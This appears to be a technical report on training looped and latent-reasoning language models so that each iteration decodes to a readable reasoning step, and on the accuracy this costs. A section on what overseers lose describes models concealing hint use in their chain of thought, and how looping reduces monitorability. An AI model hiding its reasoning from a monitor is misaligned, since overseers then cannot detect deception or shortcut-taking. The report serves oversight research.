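# Are Per-Iteration Step Targets Worth Their Cost in Latent Reasoning Models?

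## What is a step target, and why give one to each iteration?

A step target is a training signal for language models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of in text. Developers train the model so that, after a specified pass through its layers, those numbers translate into a particular written step of a solution. A person can then read what stage the computation has reached. The idea comes up mainly for looped language models, which run data through the same layers several times before outputting a word.

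### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, an operation known as attention, and then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a position after any given layer is a hidden state. At the top of the stack an output layer converts the last hidden state, h, into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

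p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W h)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights. The software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next one.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as visible tokens before its answer. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a request for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25, goes back, and arrives at 3 and 7. Every token it writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Each new token starts at the bottom of the model's stack of layers. Attention gives it access to stored vectors from earlier positions, but a result that first appears at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token. A calculation that needs more sequential operations than the stack has layers therefore requires the model to write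 some intermediate result as text. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) describes chain of thought as a kind of loop that produces one token of thought per pass.

The drawback is speed, since a trace of N tokens takes N sequential runs of the model. Latent reasoning avoids this by keeping the intermediate computation in hidden states instead of writing it out as tokens.

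### Looped models

A looped model is a transformer that applies the same layers several times; researchers also use the name recurrent-depth model. One pass through the reused layers is an iteration, and the loop count is the number of iterations the model runs. If L_loop layers repeat, L_fixed layers run once and the loop count is T, then the data pass through

effective depth = L_fixed + T × L_loop

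layers. Looping saves memory for weights but hardly any computation. Raschka works this through for Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model whose 22 layers run twice: it stores the weights of 22 layers, does the arithmetic of 44, and needs a separate cache of attention vectors for each pass.

Two public models recur in the research. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two opening layers encode the text, four layers form the loop, and two closing layers prepare the output. Write e for the encoded text and s for the loop's hidden state. The state starts as random noise, and iteration i computes

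s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

where R stands for the four looped layers, so the encoded text enters again every time. During training the team drew loop counts at random, with a mean of 32, and as a result an operator can run the finished model at many different counts.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler design for Ouro, the model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro comes in two sizes and loops its entire stack. They began training with eight iterations but cut the number to four, which remains the default, after sudden spikes in the training loss. Ouro also has a learned exit gate that can select the output of an earlier iteration when further passes are unlikely to help much.

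| | Huginn | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct layers | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| Layers in the loop | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Usual loop count | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Effective depth | 132 | 96 | 192 |
| Training tokens | 800 billion | 7.7 trillion | 7.7 trillion |

More iterations improve accuracy up to a point. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that Huginn scored 26.7% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, at 8 iterations, 38.2% at 16, 39.1% at 32 and 39.7% at 64. Over the same range, its output slowed from 78.6 tokens a second to 11.1. The smaller Ouro base model scored 41% on the general-knowledge test MMLU after one iteration and 67% after four, but fell to 64% when Zhu and colleagues extended it to eight. Both models are small by current standards, and the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes Huginn as a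 proof of concept.

### Two places to put the loop

Huginn, Ouro and Nanbeige use what this report calls the per-token layout, in which the loop runs inside the computation of each token. The model performs its iterations, outputs one token, and starts the loop again for the next, so it can still write a chain of thought as long as any other model's. The "Thinking" versions of Ouro write such chains of thought after fine-tuning on about 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and code.

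Huginn's multi-step reasoning, at least, seems to depend mostly on the steps it writes out. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instructed it to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% at 4 iterations to 4.9% at 32, then stayed flat up to 256. With written steps, the same model reached 24.9% under strict format marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. Huginn was not trained to answer without written steps, so the result shows how much looping helps without that training and leaves open how well a model built for the task could do.

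The latent-block layout removes the written chain altogether. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, place a block of extra positions between the question and the answer. These positions contain no words. There are K groups of c positions each, with each group meant to hold one reasoning step, and the model, which they call LOTUS, refines all of them together:

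h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | question), for t = 1, …, R

E is a learned starting vector for every position, f is the whole language model, and h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of hidden states after iteration t. After R iterations, the model writes the answer while attending to the final states. These R passes replace a chain of N written tokens, where R is much smaller than N. Fan and colleagues measured the reasoning phase as 2.5 to 6.9 times faster than written reasoning. The model never converts the hidden steps to text before it answers.

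An iteration means different things in the two layouts. Ouro runs four iterations per token, so a 500-token solution takes 2,000. Many of these go into choosing a comma or finishing a word, and nobody has a list of 2,000 reasoning steps to match them. In the latent-block layout, one run of R iterations covers the whole problem, so each iteration can plausibly correspond to a step of the solution. Step targets therefore fit this layout best. They could also apply to a per-token model that has to answer immediately, with no written steps.

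### What an overseer loses

Developers and outside auditors read chains of thought to catch bad behaviour, such as a model exploiting a leaked answer or planning to deceive its user. Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect such behaviour from what the model exposes. Looping increases the amount of computation between one readable token and the next, which researchers formalise as opaque serial depth. The latent-block layout leaves no written reasoning at all. Interest grew in September 2026 after press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

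The evidence of harm in the per-token layout is mixed. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave the Ouro Thinking models problems along with a hint that contained the correct answer, and checked whether the written reasoning disclosed its use. When the smaller model was instructed to conceal the hint on logic problems, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% at four iterations to 41.8% at eight. Science and engineering problems showed smaller drops, and the other five task sets showed no consistent drop. Looped models were not systematically worse than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Eight iterations is twice the count that Ouro's developers settled on after the first stage of training, though the models' success rate on most tasks held up. On these results, the per-token layout looks like a moderate worry.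 The case for concern is stronger where the hidden block replaces the text, because an overseer then has nothing to read unless someone finds a way to decode the states.

### Why unlabelled states are hard to read

The obvious approach is to decode a looped model's hidden states as they are, using either the model's own output layer or a separate decoder. The resulting set of tokens is called a readout. The best-known method, the logit lens, applies the output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the computation as though it were the last.

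Lu and colleagues tried this on Huginn, with arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. The results depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", but passing the same hidden state through Huginn's two closing layers before decoding gave digits. After the first looped layer, the pattern reversed, and the logit lens gave numbers.

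Lu and colleagues also looked for signs of step-by-step work. If Huginn solves 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result 6 should become prominent in the readout before the answer 7 does. Across 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer became more prominent together in the first few iterations, with the final answer ahead. However, Huginn solved only 19% of the full problem set, so it may be too weak at arithmetic to do much stepwise reasoning, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could miss a subtler form.

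Ouro's states are easier to decode because it is trained to predict a sensible next token after every iteration. But a next-token prediction differs from a reasoning step. When Ouro is about to write an answer, each iteration produces a provisional answer, and Ouro isn't trained to produce the intermediate result that led to it.

### The proposal

The proposed remedy is to train each iteration to decode to a reasoning step chosen in advance. For (9 + 8) × 2, the training data supply a gold trace, the reference sequence of reasoning steps: "9 + 8 = 17", then "17 × 2 = 34". The text of each step is a step label. A step target is a training loss that pushes the hidden state at a given iteration to decode to a given step label, so the first iteration should decode to the sum and the second to the product. An overseer who later runs the model on a new problem can decode each iteration, check the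 arithmetic, and see where it went wrong.

A post-loop target is a less demanding variant that applies the same kind of loss only after the last iteration. The main version of LOTUS works this way. Its K groups of positions must decode to the K steps once the loop has finished, but the earlier iterations have no targets of their own. Fan and colleagues also built LOTUS-aux, a version with per-iteration targets, in which a separate decoder reads group t at iteration t and must produce step t.

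Theory gives some reason to think the pairing could work. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model can, in principle, simulate T steps of chain of thought with T iterations. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may not find them, as the Huginn results suggest. They also point out that a looped model can produce several latent thoughts in one iteration, and for some problems the quickest method is very different from a written solution. Zhu and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one item in a network of facts connects to another. In an idealised looped transformer, the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the path length, because the model can join many short paths in parallel. A path of 1,024 links would then need on the order of ten iterations, while a link-by-link trace would have about a thousand steps. Tying each iteration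 to one human-sized step could lose that advantage.

### The legibility tax

A developer gives up some accuracy, compute, data or flexibility to make a model's reasoning readable. We call this the legibility tax.

Step targets lower accuracy if hidden states that decode neatly are worse for computing answers than the states training would otherwise find. Whether accuracy falls or rises depends on the comparison. Fan and colleagues report that supervision on the gold steps is essential to LOTUS's performance, so step targets may well improve accuracy relative to a latent model with no labels. The harder test is against a model that writes its reasoning out. Step targets also require compute to train any separate decoder, to decode states when someone wants to read them, and to run iterations that produce a tidy step when they could have advanced the solution.

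Labels are a drawback because somebody has to supply a gold trace for every training problem, and Geiping and colleagues count not needing such specially built data among the main attractions of looping. The loss of flexibility is the hardest drawback to measure. LOTUS fixes the number of groups, their width and the loop count before training, whereas Huginn can run at a loop count the operator chooses and Ouro can stop early on easy tokens.

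Per-iteration step targets are worthwhile only if their benefit to an overseer exceeds this tax. That benefit depends on the readout being faithful, meaning that it reports the computation that produced the answer. A step target rewards a state for decoding to the right words, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A state could carry "9 + 8 = 17" in a form the output layer picks up while the answer comes from another part of the same vector. The benefit must also be one that methods with a smaller tax don't provide. In the per-token layout, the overseer already has a written chain of thought without extra labels. In the latent-block layout, a post-loop target might recover the same steps without constraining the earlier iterations, and a decoder that researchers fit after training might recover enough of them without changing the model.

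## How is a looped model trained to reach a set step at each iteration?

It is hard to divide each gold trace into step targets that fit the iterations, because written steps vary in length and number across problems, while a loop produces the same number of vectors on every pass. The cleanest solution so far comes from toy problems, where the mismatch is small.

### RELAY: one operation per iteration

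Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, built a looped model that outputs a reasoning step at every iteration. They wanted to use their method, RELAY, to generate training data. A small transformer that learns chain of thought on short problems performs much worse on longer ones, while a looped model trained on the same problems declines less. So they ran the looped model on longer problems and fine-tuned an ordinary model on the steps it produced.

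Their worked example is 3×2+6÷3, with this gold trace:

3×2+6÷3 = 6+6÷3 = 6+2 = 8

Cutting "3×2+6÷3=6+6÷3=6+2=8" after each equals sign gives the question, "3×2+6÷3=", and three rounds: "6+6÷3=", "6+2=" and "8". Each round restates the whole remaining expression with one more operation worked out, so someone who saw only "6+2=" could finish the problem.

The number of iterations, T, depends on the problem's length. For arithmetic, Yu and colleagues set T to the number of operators, which works because each iteration removes exactly one operator. The example gets three iterations, for ×, + and ÷. A longer expression from the same paper, (6+9)÷(7+2×5−4×3), has six operators and reaches 3 after six iterations. The model trained on expressions with at most 15 operators, but the same rule applies to longer ones at test time, so an expression with 25 operators gets 25 iterations.

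RELAY has no separate block of latent positions. The loop runs on the positions of the question itself:

e_0 = embedding of the question

e_t = f(e_{t−1}), for t = 1, …, T

Here f is a three-layer transformer in which every position can attend to every other, and e_t is the set of hidden states after iteration t. RELAY receives the question only at the start, whereas Huginn and LOTUS receive their input again at each iteration. So e_2 must contain everything RELAY still needs at iteration 3.

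If each symbol is one token, the question takes up eight positions and every e_t contains eight vectors. The rounds have six, four and one tokens. Yu and colleagues push each round to the right-hand end and fill the space on the left with a padding marker:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | × | 2 | + | 6 | ÷ | 3 | = |
| Target at iteration 1 | – | pad | 6 | + | 6 | ÷ | 3 | = |
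| Target at iteration 2 | – | – | – | pad | 6 | + | 2 | = |
| Target at iteration 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | pad | 8 |

A dash is padding that the loss ignores. The loss includes the last padding marker before each round, because it shows where the round begins. A binary mask, M_t, equals 1 at the reasoning tokens and at that last marker, and 0 everywhere else. Iteration 1 therefore has seven scored positions, iteration 2 has five and iteration 3 has two. If a round were longer than the question, it could be split into shorter rounds.

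The per-iteration loss is then

L_iter = (1/T) Σ_t CE(P(z̃_t | e_t), z̃_t) ⊙ M_t

where z̃_t is the padded target for iteration t, P is the prediction of an output head that reads e_t, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose that at iteration 2 the head gives the token "2" a probability of 0.9. That position then adds about 0.11 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.1 it would add about 2.3. Dividing by T stops problems with many rounds from dominating the training.

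The total loss is

L = L_ans + λ L_iter

L_ans is the cross-entropy of the final answer, which a separate output head predicts from e_T. The weight λ sets how much the step loss counts relative to the answer loss, and Yu and colleagues don't report the value they used. In the example, two losses at the last iteration have 8 as their target. One head is trained to output 8 in the last position as the result of the third round, and the other is trained to output 8 as the answer.

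This kind of arithmetic suits a loop well. The same weights run at every iteration, so the model has to learn one function that maps each round to the next. That function can find an operation that is ready to compute, replace it with its value, and copy the rest. During training, each iteration passes its vectors to the next without converting them to text. Iteration 2, for example, receives the vectors in e_1, which must decode to "6+6÷3=" but may also hold other information.

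Yu and colleagues used two further tasks. One is edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another. Each round produces one row of the standard table for solving the problem, and T is the length of the shorter string. The other is finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Its intermediate results form one long row, which they split into groups of ten so that each iteration produces ten results. A list of 105 numbers gets 11 rounds, with the last number repeated to fill the final group. They chose the step size to fit the model, since nothing in the problem requires groups of ten. This is easy when a program can generate a million exact traces per task. They acknowledge that choosing an iteration count is hard for general tasks such as translation or summarisation.

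### LOTUS: a block of positions for each step

RELAY can write its rounds over the question because the rounds are no longer than the question. In word problems the steps may be longer than the question, so LOTUS gives them their own positions. For the Llama models, Fan and colleagues used R = 6 iterations and K = 6 blocks of c = 25 positions, or 150 latent positions in all. For GPT-2, the smallest model they tried, they used 13 positions per block.

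Most of their training steps are short equations. In that format, RELAY's example would become "3×2=6", "6÷3=2" and "6+2=8", the targets for blocks 1, 2 and 3. Blocks 4 to 6 would have no target. These labels contain less information than RELAY's rounds. "6÷3=2" doesn't include the 6 from the earlier product, so a reader needs the other blocks, and usually the question, to follow the calculation.

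The model processes the question once and stores the resulting attention vectors, and each iteration then revises all 150 positions with access to them. When the loop ends, the step loss compares every position with one token of the gold trace:

L_step = (1/N_step) Σ_i Σ_j CE(head(h⁽ᴿ⁾_{i,j}), T_{i,j})

T_{i,j} is token j of step i, h⁽ᴿ⁾_{i,j} is the final hidden state at position j of block i, and N_step is the number of tokens included in the loss. The head is the model's normal output layer, which also produces the answer. The loss skips any positions left over after a short step, and steps are cut off after 25 tokens.

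The answer loss needs one more run of the model. It takes the stored question and the final latent states as context and scores each token of the answer. The two losses combine as

L = L_ans + λ_step L_step

with λ_step = 0.05. The target here is post-loop, but the gradient still passes back through all the iterations, so the earlier ones learn to prepare the final states, in whatever way works.

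L_step scores each position separately, so it can fail to discourage wrong combinations of tokens. In RELAY's example, either multiplication or division could come first. If half of the training traces began with "3×2=6" and half with "6÷3=2", the first position of block 1 should give equal probability to 3 and 6, and the second should do the same for × and ÷. The step loss would then not discourage the combination "3÷". Fan and colleagues respond that the step loss only has to put probability on the right tokens. The answer depends on all the latent states together, so the answer loss favours combinations that lead to a correct result. When they removed either loss, the gold steps became much harder to decode, which fits this account.

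LOTUS also depends on a curriculum. Training starts from a model that already writes out its reasoning, and the first epoch is ordinary chain-of-thought training. Each later epoch replaces one more written step with a latent block and adds one more iteration, until there are six latent blocks. The model still writes the remaining steps as text, so the early blocks have to contain the information those steps need.

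### Moving the LOTUS targets into the loop

In LOTUS-aux, where a separate decoder has to produce step t from block t at iteration t, the step loss is

L_aux = −(1/N_step) Σ_t Σ_m log g(T_{t,m} | h⁽ᵗ⁾_t, T_{t,<m})

Here g is the decoder's probability for token m of the step, given block t and the correct tokens before m. In the arithmetic example, block 1 must decode to "3×2=6" after iteration 1, block 2 to "6÷3=2" after iteration 2, and block 3 to "6+2=8" after iteration 3. L_aux replaces L_step in the total loss, with the same weight.

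The decoder is a full-size copy of the language model. Fan and colleagues tried smaller decoders and found them unstable in training. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, so a developer can drop it after training, but this kind of readout requires running it.

Fan and colleagues also tested per-iteration targets with the main output layer in place of the decoder. They say only that this version reads h⁽ᵗ⁾ at each iteration, so it is unclear whether only block t has a target at iteration t or every block does. Switching from post-loop to per-iteration targets changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, raising it with one way of decoding and lowering it with the other.

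The LOTUS-aux schedule has a drawback for an overseer. After iteration 1, block 1 has to decode to the first step, but the loop then revises it five more times, and the answer attends only to the states after iteration 6. No loss requires the final version of block 1 to decode to the same step. A post-loop target avoids this problem because the step loss and the answer both use h⁽ᴿ⁾, but it doesn't guarantee the order in which the steps appear. RELAY has a milder version of the problem, since the answer comes from e_T and earlier rounds influence it only through later states.

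### Step labels without a loop

Step targets also work on models that produce latent tokens one after another. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Coconut, an earlier method in which the model appends its last hidden state to its input as though it were the next token. After K of these latent tokens, the model writes the answer in text. Each latent token requires its own run of the model, so run k has much the same role as iteration k in LOTUS-aux.

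SIM-CoT adds a decoder with the same architecture as the model. It receives latent token z_k and nothing else from the problem, and must write out step k:

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,<t})

where y_{k,t} is token t of step k. An answer loss completes the objective, with a weight on each part. In the arithmetic example, the single vector z_2 would have to contain all of "6÷3=2", where LOTUS has 25 vectors for the job. On the other hand, z_2 stays in the sequence unchanged once the model has produced it. The answer can attend to the very vector that carries the label, so SIM-CoT has a per-run target without the drawback of LOTUS-aux.

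Wei and colleagues wanted the labels mainly for stability. When they trained Coconut with five latent tokens, the vectors became nearly identical. Decoding them gave mostly numbers, with the plus and minus signs gone, and accuracy collapsed. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the answer loss, which doesn't specify which latent token should hold which step.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a related problem in the gradients. When they trained GPT-2 to use six latent steps with only the answer as a target, most of the training signal reached the first step and little reached the other five. The model did no better than one with no latent steps. A step target helps because it gives every latent state its own training signal. The severity of the problem seems to depend on the architecture, because LOTUS trained without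 any step loss still performed far better than the same model answering directly.

None of these methods makes the model use the decoded text, but *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does. The model reads the question in short chunks. After each chunk, a one-layer decoder writes a thought in words if there is one to write, and a second small network compresses those words into vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk. The thought therefore reaches later chunks only through text that a person can read, although the model can still attend to its hidden states from earlier chunks.

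This requires matching steps to places in the question instead. In one example, a coin starts as heads, Alice flips it, and then Bob flips it. The label "tails" belongs right after Alice's flip, the earliest point at which a reader could infer it. Amos and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, find these points, or used hand-written rules where the task was regular enough. The labels also speed up training because they provide the correct thoughts in advance, so the model can process all the chunks in parallel as though it had already produced those thoughts.

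### Targets that don't assign steps

Chen and colleagues divide the methods into two kinds. In what they call generative reconstruction, which includes step targets, a decoder has to recover the text of a step from a latent state. In geometric compression, the latent state has to move close to a vector that an encoder made from the step. They argue for reconstruction because it lets the model arrange its hidden states in any way that keeps the text recoverable. Two other methods match vectors, and neither assigns particular steps to particular iterations.

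CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, uses one model as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model sees the question and the written gold trace. As the student, it sees the question and produces six latent tokens in place of the trace. Both then arrive at the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's, across all M layers:

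L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l |h_teacher^l − h_student^l|

This loss trains only the student. The full objective is a weighted sum of L_KD and two ordinary text losses, one for the teacher's trace and answer and one for the student's answer. Shen and colleagues delete the last step of every trace because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. In the arithmetic example, the teacher would see "3×2=6" and "6÷3=2" but not "6+2=8". The six latent tokens have no individual targets, so the model can divide the work among them in any way that produces the right state at the colon.

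LLoCoT is a looped model, and it does have a target at every iteration. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, first use a separately trained encoder to compress the whole reasoning trace into 64 vectors. A small trainable network then converts these into a form that suits the language model. The looped model starts from 64 learned vectors and refines them twice. After each iteration it predicts a mean and a spread for every target vector, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true targets under that prediction. The means from the first iteration feed into the second. The objective is

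L = λ_NF (L_final + α L_intermediate) + λ_CE L_answer

where L_intermediate applies to every iteration before the last.

LLoCoT trains both iterations toward the same 64 vectors. RELAY's first iteration has to reach "6+6÷3=", whereas LLoCoT's has to produce a rough summary of the entire solution, which the next iteration improves. No vector is assigned to the division or to the final sum. Grau García and colleagues need reasoning traces for training but never have to split them into steps, which is convenient for their programming tasks, where the boundaries between steps are less obvious than in arithmetic. However, an overseer gets no step to check at either iteration, because a target at each iteration makes the model readable only if the target is itself a piece of text.

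The table lists what each method requires. "Step labels" means that someone has divided the trace into steps; CODI and LLoCoT still need the trace itself.

| Method | Step labels | Fixed number of steps | Extra decoder | Alignment of steps to iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAY | Yes | No, but the number must follow from the problem's length | A second output head | Round t at iteration t |
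| LOTUS, post-loop | Yes | Up to 6 latent steps | None | None; step i belongs to block i |
| LOTUS, per-iteration, main output layer | Yes | Up to 6 latent steps | None | A target at each iteration |
| LOTUS-aux | Yes | Up to 6 latent steps | Full-size copy of the model | Step t at iteration t |
| SIM-CoT | Yes | K, chosen in advance | Same architecture as the model | Step k at latent token k |
| Thinking States | Yes | No | One-layer decoder, also needed to answer | None; steps belong to places in the question |
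| CODI | No, except that the last step must be removable | No; 6 latent tokens | None | None |
| LLoCoT | No | No; 64 vectors | None, but an encoder and a converter to build the targets | None; every iteration has the same target |

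## How much accuracy do step targets cost?

In the LOTUS experiments, a model with per-iteration step targets scored 3.3 percentage points below the same model writing out its reasoning, 1.8 points below a version with post-loop targets, and 4.9 points above a version with no step targets. Whether per-iteration targets lower accuracy therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise have built, and each comparison has its own weaknesses.

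### The LOTUS comparison

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about three billion parameters, on GSM8k-Aug, which has 385,000 grade-school math problems with solutions in short equations. They tested on the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. The latent versions all had the same blocks, loop count and answer loss, and differed only in the extra training signal for the latent states.

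| Extra training signal | GSM8K accuracy | Per-iteration targets (main output layer) minus this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | +4.9 |
| CODI's vector matching | 64.4% | +3.8 |
| Per-iteration targets, main output layer | 68.2% | – |
| Post-loop targets, separate decoder | 68.4% | −0.2 |
| Per-iteration targets, separate decoder (LOTUS-aux) | 69.9% | −1.7 |
| Post-loop targets, main output layer (LOTUS) | 70.0% | −1.8 |
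| No latent states; written chain of thought | 71.5% | −3.3 |

On this test, 1.8 points is about 24 questions. Fan and colleagues trained the post-loop version with three random seeds and report 70.0 ± 0.9, where 0.9 is the standard deviation between runs. They give no spread for the 68.2%. If it comes from a single run and such runs vary equally, its difference from a three-run average has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point (0.9 × √(1 + 1/3)). The gain of 4.9 points is much too large to be chance. The loss of 1.8 points is probably real, but it is less than two standard deviations, so another run could easily halve it.

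The better schedule also depends on the decoder. Moving the targets from the end of the loop to each iteration lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with the main output layer and raised it by 1.5 points with the separate decoder. Fan and colleagues suggest that post-loop targets suit the main output layer because the early blocks can keep improving until the loop ends. They say per-iteration targets possibly help with the separate decoder because that decoder lengthens the gradient's path, and reading block t at iteration t shortens it again. They didn't test either explanation. Averaged over the two decoders, per-iteration targets reached 69.05% and post-loop targets 69.2%, so these results give little sign that the per-iteration schedule itself lowers accuracy.

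The version with the main output layer may also have had a harder task. Fan and colleagues leave unclear whether every block had a target at every iteration. If so, the last block had to decode to the last step after a single iteration, before the model had much chance to work it out. Some of the 1.8 points could come from this requirement and disappear under a schedule that gives each block its target later.

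### Smaller and larger models

LOTUS-aux, the version that pairs step t with iteration t, did much worse on small models. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for LOTUS-aux and several alternatives. The 8B results come from Wei and colleagues, who added SIM-CoT's step targets to CODI.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% | 39.5% |
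| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT step targets | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| LOTUS, post-loop | 44.1 ± 0.7% | 57.3 ± 0.2% | 70.0 ± 0.9% | – |
| LOTUS-aux, per-iteration | 35.5 ± 4.5% | 55.4 ± 0.2% | 69.9 ± 0.9% | – |
| Written chain of thought | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% | 71.7% |

LOTUS-aux was less accurate than post-loop LOTUS by 8.6 points on GPT-2, 1.9 on the 1B model and 0.1 on the 3B model. The large spread on GPT-2 means some training runs went far worse than others. Adding CODI's loss to LOTUS-aux raised GPT-2's accuracy to 38.1% but lowered the 1B model's to 50.6%, with a spread of 4.7 points.

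Either the per-iteration schedule or the decoder could explain this, because post-loop LOTUS and LOTUS-aux differ in both, and Fan and colleagues report no small-model runs that change only one of them. The decoder is the more likely cause. Fan and colleagues found lightweight decoders unstable in training, and the decoder used with GPT-2 is a copy of GPT-2, so it is also small. They also name two general drawbacks of a separate decoder. The step loss no longer trains the model through the layer that produces the answer, and during training the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens of each step, which it won't have later.

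In the largest of these tests, the 8B run, step targets still added 3.0 points to CODI, but the result was 7.6 points below written chain of thought. SIM-CoT has to fit each step into a single vector, so this gap may be weak evidence about a looped model with wider blocks. When Fan and colleagues trained post-loop LOTUS with one position per block, it scored 49.7%. It scored 67.5% with five positions, 68.4% with ten and 70.0% with 25. The 49.7% score exaggerates the effect of width, because LOTUS cuts each step label to the length of its block, so a model with one position has a target for only the first token of each step.

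### The version with no step targets still used labels

The gain of 4.9 points measures what step targets add to a curriculum that already uses the same labels, not the difference between using labelled reasoning and using none. The version that scored 63.3% still went through the LOTUS curriculum, which begins with written reasoning and removes one written step at a time, so it had learned a good deal from the gold traces before it had to answer without writing anything.

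The same model scored 38.3% when fine-tuned to answer directly, 25 points below the version with no step targets. The loop, the extra positions and the curriculum could each account for part of that difference. The curriculum doesn't always produce a gain that large. In Wei and colleagues' results on the 1B model, Coconut, which uses the curriculum without a loop, scored 33.2%, against 28.8% for direct answers.

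Chen and colleagues separated some of these factors in GPT-2, using the same training set. Their models produce latent states one after another, as Coconut does, and all started from a version of GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

| Training method | Best GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no latent states | 18.7% |
| Six latent states, answer loss only | 18.3% |
| Six latent states, answer loss and step targets | 18.2% |
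| Curriculum, no step targets | 31.2% |
| Curriculum and step targets, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| Curriculum and step targets, two vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written chain of thought | 43.1% |

The third row shows that step targets added nothing without the curriculum. With it, they added 3.7 points at the same width, close to the gain in LOTUS. The last latent version gained another 4.2 points, but it had twice as many vectors, and Chen and colleagues don't report a two-vector version without step targets for comparison.

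The curriculum works because the model has to predict the written steps that remain. When Chen and colleagues introduced the latent states just as gradually but left out those written steps, accuracy stayed at 18.7%. Resetting the optimiser mattered more than the step targets did. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and Chen and colleagues erased these each time they replaced another step. Without the reset, the curriculum alone reached 24.7% instead of 31.2%. A difference of a few points between two latent methods can therefore come from details unrelated to where the targets are placed.

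### Why the final answer trains latent steps poorly

Chen and colleagues explain these results with information theory. Let S_t be the text of step t and L_t the latent state that should hold it. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing L_t reduces the uncertainty about S_t:

I(L_t; S_t) = H(S_t) − H(S_t | L_t)

H(S_t) is the entropy of the step, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(S_t | L_t) is the entropy that remains once L_t is known. The training data fix the first term. Nobody can compute the second directly, but a decoder that tries to recover the step from L_t provides a limit, since its average loss can't be lower than the remaining entropy. It follows that

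I(L_t; S_t) ≥ H(S_t) − decoder loss

Suppose a step has four equally likely versions, so its entropy is 2 bits. If a decoder recovers the step from the latent state with an average loss of 0.5 bits, the state must contain at least 1.5 bits of information about the step. Lowering the loss on a step target raises this minimum.

The answer loss gives no such guarantee. It rewards the latent states for helping to predict the answer, and any one of them can do so while the others stay empty. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the answer loss acted on each state, using the size of its gradient:

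G(t) = ‖∂L_ans / ∂L_t‖

This is how Chen and colleagues found that answer-only training mostly affects the first latent state. During training, the validation loss fell early and later rose again, while the latent states drifted away from the region containing the embeddings of written steps. They describe this as a shortcut, in which the model relies on the first state and never learns to distribute the computation across the others.

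Adding step targets without the curriculum left the gradient concentrated on the first state. Chen and colleagues think each state learned to hold just enough information for the decoder, while the model reached its answer without using that state. The curriculum prevents this because the model needs the latent version of step 1 to write step 2. If they are right, a step target makes a state informative about its step, but something else, such as the curriculum, has to make the model use the state.

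They also froze the best version of each model and trained a common decoder, called the Unified Latent Probe, to recover the gold steps from its latent states. Models whose steps were easier to recover also scored higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that the information kept in the latent states limits reasoning accuracy. The experiments fit this conclusion but don't prove that recoverable steps cause correct answers. They cover only a handful of training methods on one small model, and the methods that made steps recoverable also gave the model more practice with the steps.

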